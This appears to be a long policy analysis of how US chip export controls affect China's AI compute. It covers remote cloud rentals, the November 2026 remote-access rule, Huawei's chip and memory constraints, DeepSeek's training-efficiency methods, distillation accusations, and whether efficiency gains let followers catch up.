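ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e for the compute China could access remotely. It added up known and reported clusters, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to account for unreported ones. This estimate has the same weakness as the smuggling estimates, because nobody knows how large the multiplier should be. American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese customers.

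Individual contracts can be large. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, according to China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). If they are all Blackwell chips with 2.5 times the power of an H100, the lease provides 250,000 H100e. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that American officials reportedly capped licences to buy the older H200 at 75,000 chips per Chinese customer. Tencent could therefore rent more and faster chips than it could buy.

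In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that remote access would supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. According to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Institute expected China's total to grow from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the rented part to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. According to the Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026), the Institute also attributed about 22 percent of the current total to smuggling, which would be about a million H100 equivalents.

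By these figures, losing all rented compute would set China's quantity of compute back by roughly six to nine months, if nothing replaced it and smuggling continued as before. The Institute forecasts that China's compute without rentals will grow from 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 6 million at the end of 2027, a factor of 1.67. At that rate, it would take about six months to grow from 3.6 million to 4.6 million, the 2026 total with rentals, and about nine months to grow from 6 million to 8.8 million, the 2027 total with rentals. The setback to training could be larger, because the rented chips include some of the newest ones.

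### What followed the November 2026 rule

On 18 November 2026, two days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access, Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone would have less advanced compute, regardless of when they had begun leasing or building abroad, and that the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned the next day that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

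Smaller developers may be more exposed. 정 cites Reuters reports that Z.ai was having difficulty with GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release in November, and that Moonshot thought losing foreign compute could stretch the time between its main releases from six months to more than a year.

Companies reacted before the grace period for existing data centres ended. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. According to Nanos and colleagues, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. The Emirati company DAMAC, which had supplied Nvidia compute to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia.

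Nvidia had its own reasons for caution. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, though he was back in the post by early December. Nvidia also stopped shipping the H200 to China, which American rules still allowed under licence. Some of the disruption therefore comes from Nvidia's decisions rather than directly from the rule, and could ease if the company becomes less cautious.

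### Do leaks show that denial fails?

Critics of the controls can point out that smuggling and renting roughly doubled the compute available to Chinese companies. Any estimate of how much compute the controls denied China would have been badly wrong if it left these sources out, much as the American analysts of 1947 were wrong about Soviet uranium. But the amount smuggled and rented doesn't measure how much more China would have bought if it could have bought freely.

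Prices provide some evidence that the controls limited how many chips buyers could get, even where they failed to keep the chips out. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one case a dealer sold about $50 million of servers for $103 million. Buyers pay such prices only when they can't get enough chips more cheaply, and at double the price a fixed budget buys half as many. Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's maintenance, which may make them harder to use in large clusters.

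Supporters of the controls can point to the reactions of November 2026. Tencent's statement is good evidence that the company had no adequate replacement ready after four years of controls, because a listed company has little reason to alarm its investors. However, it might welcome an outside explanation for models that were already late. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore quoted by ABC News, says that Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on the most advanced Nvidia chips.

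This dependence shows that Nvidia's chips are hard to replace quickly, and the distress is evidence about what a stricter control could do. Neither shows that the earlier controls were keeping the chips from Chinese companies. Before November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba could use chips in Malaysia that they could not legally import, so for much of their training the controls had changed where the chips were more than whether the companies could use them.

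Blocking one source of computing power can also push companies towards another. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies had more reason to buy smuggled chips, and Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why smuggling grew that year. Companies that lose access to data centres in Malaysia may turn to smugglers again. The United States plans to make smuggling harder by increasing the number of its export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026 and, if Congress pays for them, 65 a year later.

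The reactions so far are mostly predictions because the grace period has not ended. Moonshot's warning can be checked against its 2027 releases. If it still releases a major model every six months, it will have found other compute, needed less than it thought, or kept its access despite the rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, much less than the multi-year delays that earlier forecasters expected.

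Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise American compute in 2027 from 6 times China's to 12 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China can make itself.

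## Chinese chips and the memory shortage

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has recently been the main limit on how many AI chips China can make. On 8 September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that a shortage of HBM would cut Huawei's output from 805,000 AI chips in 2025 to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026. They expected Huawei to use up its foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and then depend on the Chinese memory maker CXMT. They expected CXMT to make 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They assumed no smuggling.

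Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will instead make 1.5 million chips in 2026, five times the top of that range. The estimate is based on a model of Huawei's memory supplies, not a count of finished chips, but it matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship.

| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Treatment in the September 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 chips |
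| Slower memory | 750,000 | Considered, but judged unsuitable |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 | 280,000 | Expected to run out by the end of 2025 |
| HBM smuggled in 2025 and 2026 | 230,000 | Left out by assumption |

The two figures for Chinese HBM are close, but Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's numbers for CXMT's capacity, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. Slower memory accounts for about 60 percent of the difference between the totals.

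The shortage did affect Huawei's older chip, the 910C. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of them in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI thinks Huawei has enough memory for only 430,000.

Huawei announced its substitute ten days after SemiAnalysis published its forecast. In a speech on 18 September, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) said that the Ascend 950PR, a chip with cheaper memory, would be available in the first quarter of 2026. New chips usually take years to design, so Huawei must have been working on this one well before the forecast.

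### What slower memory costs

The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second instead of 4. Huawei calls the memory a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

How much the slower memory matters depends on how many tokens, the pieces of text a model handles, the chip processes at once. For each step the chip has to read the model's weights and calculate with them. If it does both at the same time, the step takes

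t = max(W / b, 2Wn / c),

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, b is the memory bandwidth, n is the number of tokens processed together, and c is the number of operations the chip performs each second. The 2 is there because each one-byte weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Both chips perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at this precision.

| Tokens processed together | Speed of the 950PR relative to the 950DT |
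|---|---|
| 1 to 125 | 40 percent |
| 200 | 64 percent |
| 313 or more | 100 percent |

Prefill often handles thousands of tokens together, so the slower memory does not delay it. Xu says the same of the recommendation systems that choose products and videos for users. In decoding, each user gets one token at a time, so n is the number of users the chip serves together. Serving many users at once helps, but long conversations remain slow because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, which the formula leaves out.

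A company can use 950PRs for prefill and then 950DTs for decoding, but it still needs some chips with HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, 950PRs make up half of Huawei's chips in 2026 and about 43 percent of their computing power, but only about 31 percent of their memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues had rejected slower memory because it suits neither large services nor modern reinforcement learning, both of which involve a lot of decoding. They were largely right about those uses but overlooked how much other work a chip with slow memory could do. Nvidia also sells a chip with about the same speed and bandwidth as the 950PR.

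HBM still seems to be scarce, judging by prices. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 percent from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) puts the rise at 60 percent. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,000 it offers about half as much.

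### Less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The share is at most 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

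McGuire's forecast of 4 percent for 2026 assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips. If Huawei made only 1 million, McGuire expected its share to be under 3 percent. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of Huawei chips is halfway between these two figures, but its estimate of Huawei's share is close to 4 percent, partly because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make fewer chips than McGuire did.

McGuire's forecast has held up better than SemiAnalysis's, but it was also easier to get right. If Huawei had made only 300,000 910Cs, its share would have been about 1 percent. Both forecasts correctly implied that Huawei would not rival Nvidia in 2026, but SemiAnalysis's was badly misleading about how many chips Chinese companies could buy from Huawei.

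Patel and colleagues also estimated that, with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 from the processor dies SMIC could supply. That would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output. On that estimate, the memory shortage has prevented almost four-fifths of Huawei's potential production. The loss from export controls is probably smaller, because memory is scarce worldwide and Huawei would still have had to compete with Nvidia for it without controls. To reach that total, Huawei would also have needed to package and sell six times as many chips as in 2025.

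### Making HBM in China

ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* divides HBM into the memory dies, a base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that holds the stack together. CXMT faces different obstacles in each.

The Information reported in *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October 2026, Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that CXMT would start production within two months, even though only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Hess (2026) attributed the decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on importing equipment in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*.

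A low yield can improve quickly, because small gains at each layer multiply. Suppose a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it. If each layer succeeds 84 percent of the time, 25 percent of the stacks work. If each layer succeeds 96 percent of the time, 72 percent of the stacks work. CXMT also has money to spend on improvements. *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the worldwide shortage has sharply raised the company's profits.

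But Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume in late November, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Without those chips, Huawei's total would fall to 1.26 million and its output to about 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI also projects what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. It breaks Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two factors, Nvidia's larger supply of usable HBM and the greater computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte.

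| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

By 2028 Huawei would have much more memory, but its weaker processors would get less computing power from it. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese HBM would let Huawei make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

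The projection for 2028 puts Huawei at about 1 percent of Nvidia, but that is a minimum because it leaves out slower memory, stockpiles and smuggling. The same method gives Huawei the equivalent of only about 120,000 H100s in 2026, a seventh of Epoch AI's full estimate. Epoch AI sees no plan to use slower memory in Huawei's published specifications through 2029. But in September 2026 Huawei announced a 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If "PR" means the same as it did for the 950, Huawei intends to keep using slower memory.

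### Older machines and smaller dies

SMIC makes Huawei's processors without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints fine patterns with very short-wavelength light. It instead uses repeated exposures on older machines, placing each new set of lines between the earlier ones.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20 percent more, and thinks China probably won't have its own EUV machines until after 2030. Huawei is trying to replace other foreign chipmaking equipment as well. Its toolmaking company, SiCarrier, has raised $2.8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues.

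Huawei has also shrunk the two dies in each chip, from about 665 square millimetres apiece in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. To illustrate the effect of defects, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same rate of defects, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work and 35 percent of the 950's. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield about 3.3 times as many good ones. A 950 has about 64 percent of the 910C's computing power, so Huawei would get roughly twice as much compute from each wafer.

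Using smaller dies saves wafers, which were no longer the scarcest input. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and thought 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. The smaller dies don't save memory. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026 has about 15 percent less computing power per gigabyte of HBM than the 910C.

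McGuire noticed that Huawei's new chip would be weaker than its old one, and thought this might mean SMIC was struggling to make advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with this, because a factory with many defects has more reason to choose small dies.

Huawei still plans to double computing power with the 960 and again with the 970, due in late 2028. Because SMIC's process is improving so little, most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei has brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027, but admits that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects the 970 to nearly match the computing power of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

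Huawei eventually hopes to stack one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first phone chip with stacked logic has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre. Stacking large AI dies is much harder. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer phone stacks would work, compared with only about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia's. American export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, so this route is more open to China than EUV.

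### Larger clusters

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 of its 910C chips, and its next, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu says the new system will have 6.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia system that contains 72 chips. But it uses 114 times as many chips, so by Huawei's figures each Nvidia chip has about 17 times the computing power of a 950DT.

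Linking so many chips takes more switches and optical connections, which use more power and space and fail more often. China can probably supply the power, since McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States. Communication between chips is a harder problem. Every chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, but distant chips in the SuperPoD share connections that can become congested. Programmers therefore have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

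By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 clusters of 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), up from about 300 a year earlier. A larger cluster lets weak chips work on bigger problems, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

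Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia. But it plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, equal to half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

### Alibaba and Cambricon

Other Chinese companies design AI chips too. Morgan Stanley projected in May 2026 that Huawei would have 62 percent of the domestic market that year, Cambricon 14 percent, and Alibaba and Baidu about 5 percent each, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. Morgan Stanley's figures also show Cambricon's 690 and Huawei's 950 producing 50 to 150 percent more tokens a second than Nvidia's H20. Alibaba says its new Zhenwu M890 has three times the performance of its predecessor.

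If market shares matched shares of computing power, which is only roughly true, all Chinese chips together would equal about 1.4 million H100s, or 6 percent of Nvidia's output. Chinese chipmakers also compete with one another for the same scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as its rivals grow. Cambricon raised the price of its 690 chip by 20 to 30 percent in two months, which suggests that the shortage affects it too.

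### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has since fallen to almost nothing, while Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. AsiaOne credits the controls with helping Huawei become a prominent supplier. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Xu told customers in 2025 that the restrictions had forced Huawei to build its own supply chain.

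Patel and colleagues reply that China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, and the dates support this. All About Industries' *Memory Boom in Data Centers Bottlenecks in DRAM and HBM* recounts that the city government of Hefei backed the founding of CXMT in 2016, after a Chinese state company failed to buy the American memory maker Micron. Huawei released its first Ascend chip in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List.

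These dates show that China would have had an AI chip industry without the controls, though perhaps with fewer customers. The state can pay for factories, but Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia when they can get it. The controls push these companies towards Huawei, whose engineers improve its software by learning from the problems that demanding customers find. Epoch AI thinks this has begun but that Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

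The controls on memory and equipment have the opposite effect. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so for now a protected market brings it higher prices and more money to invest, but few extra chips. In principle, the United States could have sold Nvidia chips freely while withholding HBM and advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei would then have faced a shortage and a stronger competitor. China might have protected Huawei anyway, as it did when it discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

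## Getting more from fewer chips

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, even with smuggled and rented chips, so they have worked on getting the same results with less. Their improvements lower the requirement R in the formula for a denial estimate, T = (R − S) / F, and analysts tend to hold R fixed. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result fourfold each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take 2,500 next year and 625 the year after.

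### A training run for $5.6 million

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could sell the H800, which has slower chip-to-chip links, to China until October 2023.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
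| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training on examples and graded tasks | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

With 2,048 chips, the total comes to about 57 days.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which added a stage of reinforcement learning to V3 so that the model worked through problems step by step before answering. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Many people compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American AI companies were spending.

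That comparison sets the cost of one training run against the budgets of whole companies. The $5.576 million is the assumed cost of renting the chips for the final run. DeepSeek's report states that this excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the further training that produced R1.

That month Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, gave a better comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was still well ahead of V3 on some tasks. He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, the V3 run used about 4 percent of the company's chips for two months. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favours export controls, but by his figures V3 was still several times cheaper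 to train than a comparable American model.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small calculation scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best eight, while a shared part of the network handles every token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so pretraining took about

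6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Using all 671 billion of V3's weights for every token would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic. The real saving is much smaller, because a model that used all its weights could match V3 with fewer of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a figure of about twofold, taken from earlier research. Using only some of the weights for each token doesn't save memory, because the chips must still hold all of them.

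DeepSeek also saved memory by compressing the record of each conversation that slows down decoding. This record consists of two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which a model uses to produce later tokens. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs the keys and values from it. This helps mainly when running the model, and it reduces the need for high-bandwidth memory.

DeepSeek also saved computing time by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Rounding errors can build up at this lower precision, so its engineers gave each small group of numbers its own scale to keep one very large value from spoiling the precision of all the others. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, so they moved the running totals to a more precise format after every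 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of its level with 16-bit arithmetic.

The remaining problem was communication. DeepSeek spread the experts over eight servers, so tokens had to travel between chips, which took about as long as the calculations. Doing both at once could therefore take about half as long as doing one after the other. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, in which the chips calculate with one batch of data while they send another. It also sent each token to at most four servers and reserved part of every chip for communication.

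DeepSeek's most direct response to the H800's slow links was to overlap communication with calculation. It also saved enough memory to avoid splitting single layers across several chips, a common technique that needs very fast links. The expert design, the compressed memory and the 8-bit arithmetic would have saved money on any chip.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by making developers more efficient. Amodei replied that they were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese companies pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity", which he attributed to a shortage of capital as well as the controls. Alibaba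 planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would therefore have had a strong reason to economise even if they could have bought any chip.

### The Chinese models of 2026

The leading Chinese models have since become much larger, while using an even smaller share of their weights for each token.

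| Model | Total weights | Used for each token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1 percent |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7 percent |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as the earlier V3.2, and a tenth as much memory for keys and values. Even with these savings, DeepSeek used more compute for training. By the formula above, pretraining V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about three times as many operations as pretraining V3.

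According to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), Moonshot puts Kimi K3's efficiency gain over its predecessor, K2, at about 2.5 times. The company released K3.1 Pro only 99 days after K3. It improved the model without repeating the pretraining, by putting much more compute into reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro raised the score on an index of benchmarks from about 44 to 55. Moonshot also plans a still larger model, however.

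Less is public about the chips used for these models than about those used for V3. Moonshot published software for running K3 faster on Nvidia's H20, and tested the model's programming on the H200 and on another supplier's chips. None of this shows where Moonshot trained K3. A White House official says it used Nvidia chips in Thailand. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. That is a real advance on DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei chips, but post-training has usually taken much less computing than pre-training. For V3, it took 0.2 percent of the chip-hours.

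Efficiency has not ended the shortage either. Yicai, which published 吕's article, also reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions in July 2026 because it was short of compute.

### Learning from other developers

A developer can also save compute by building on others' work. Chan notes that Z.ai has adopted a DeepSeek method that makes a model attend to only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method that other researchers had published. Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, so another company can start from a finished model and use compute only for further training. For example, anyone can download the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

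In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers can do this with another company's model even if its weights are secret. The student model doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. Developers also routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, and built V4 by training separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one.

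In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American companies' models without permission on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and describes DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure as misleading because it left out the true cost of data obtained this way.

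China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

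The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both, so it can only have contributed to later versions. The quantities suggest that distillation was a supplement for V3. The agencies describe billions of tokens taken by all six companies together, and even 10 billion would be less than 0.1 percent of the text used to pretrain V3. However, a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal in post-training. The agencies probably know more than they published, but this evidence fits Chan's judgement that distillation is serious but does not fully explain Chinese progress better than it fits their claim that distillation is the core.

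Distillation makes Chinese developers partly dependent on American ones, because someone has to train the stronger model first. It can help a follower catch up faster, but it is a poor way to take the lead.

### The leader can use the same methods

The main counterargument is that American companies can also become more efficient and apply their gains to more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance by making it cheaper. The performance effect gives every developer, including the leader, better performance for a given budget.

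Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and both become four times as efficient each year. Even if neither buys another chip, their effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) changes as follows.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 10 |
| After one year | 400 | 40 |
| After two years | 1,600 | 160 |

Within two years the follower passes the leader's starting level, but the leader still has ten times as much. Anyone who forecast that the follower would stay behind was right, but anyone who forecast that it would take a decade to reach 100 was badly wrong.

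Amodei makes the same argument about DeepSeek. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, so a cost one-eighth of theirs would have been normal. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods and still spend billions, because better models are worth so much that companies put their savings into larger training runs.

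Their spending since then fits this prediction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, but Anthropic is not using efficiency to get by with fewer chips.

Efficiency gains help a follower match the leader's largest training run only if they outpace the leader's own gains. The rival in the earlier calculation, whose compute doubled every year, could match the largest run for about three years. If its efficiency also grew 50 percent a year relative to the leader's, it could do so for almost seven. Chinese developers may struggle to keep such gains to themselves because they publish so much. Pilz and colleagues expect leading companies to develop private improvements, which would widen the gap.

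The leader's advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Extra compute helps little there, and followers catch up. A government that fears a particular dangerous ability should worry more about the access effect than about who has the best model.

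### How fast efficiency improves, and for whom

Researchers trying to measure these gains have measured different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate of decline in the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how much less compute later developers need to match an existing model.

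| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Training, as a guess | about 4 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training | 4 to 5 times, but possibly as little as 1 or as much as 10 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running | about 3 times |
| MIRI | Training, for those catching up | 16 to 60 times |

The last estimate is the most relevant to a follower, but it is also the least secure. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The reader argued that their developers had used an unusual amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with less. The agreement among the other figures is also weaker evidence than it appears. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*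 argues that running costs have fallen mostly because developers distil better models into small ones, which differs from training the best models more cheaply.

Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) compared the training methods and public datasets of 2019 with those of recent years, and found that the datasets accounted for more of the gain. This helps followers, since anyone can download a public dataset.

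Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion favours the leader. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from small models and retrained them, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

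In their extrapolation, the advantage over the LSTM grows by 63 percent for every 4.1-fold increase in compute. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gets a little less than half the leader's gain. If the gains from future discoveries grow with compute in the same way, restricting chips will also limit how much a rival benefits from them.

The evidence for this is still limited. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the results for large models are extrapolations. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training. DeepSeek is not a small developer by the study's standards, since pretraining V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the study assumes for a typical notable model of 2023. The scale effect therefore hurts a university much more than it hurts DeepSeek or Moonshot.

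A chip shortage may hinder a company more in discovering new methods than in copying them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that works best at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so developers may have to use a lot of compute before they recognise its value. A company short of chips can run fewer large tests, but it can still copy the method once someone else publishes it.

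## Capability lag and compute volume lag

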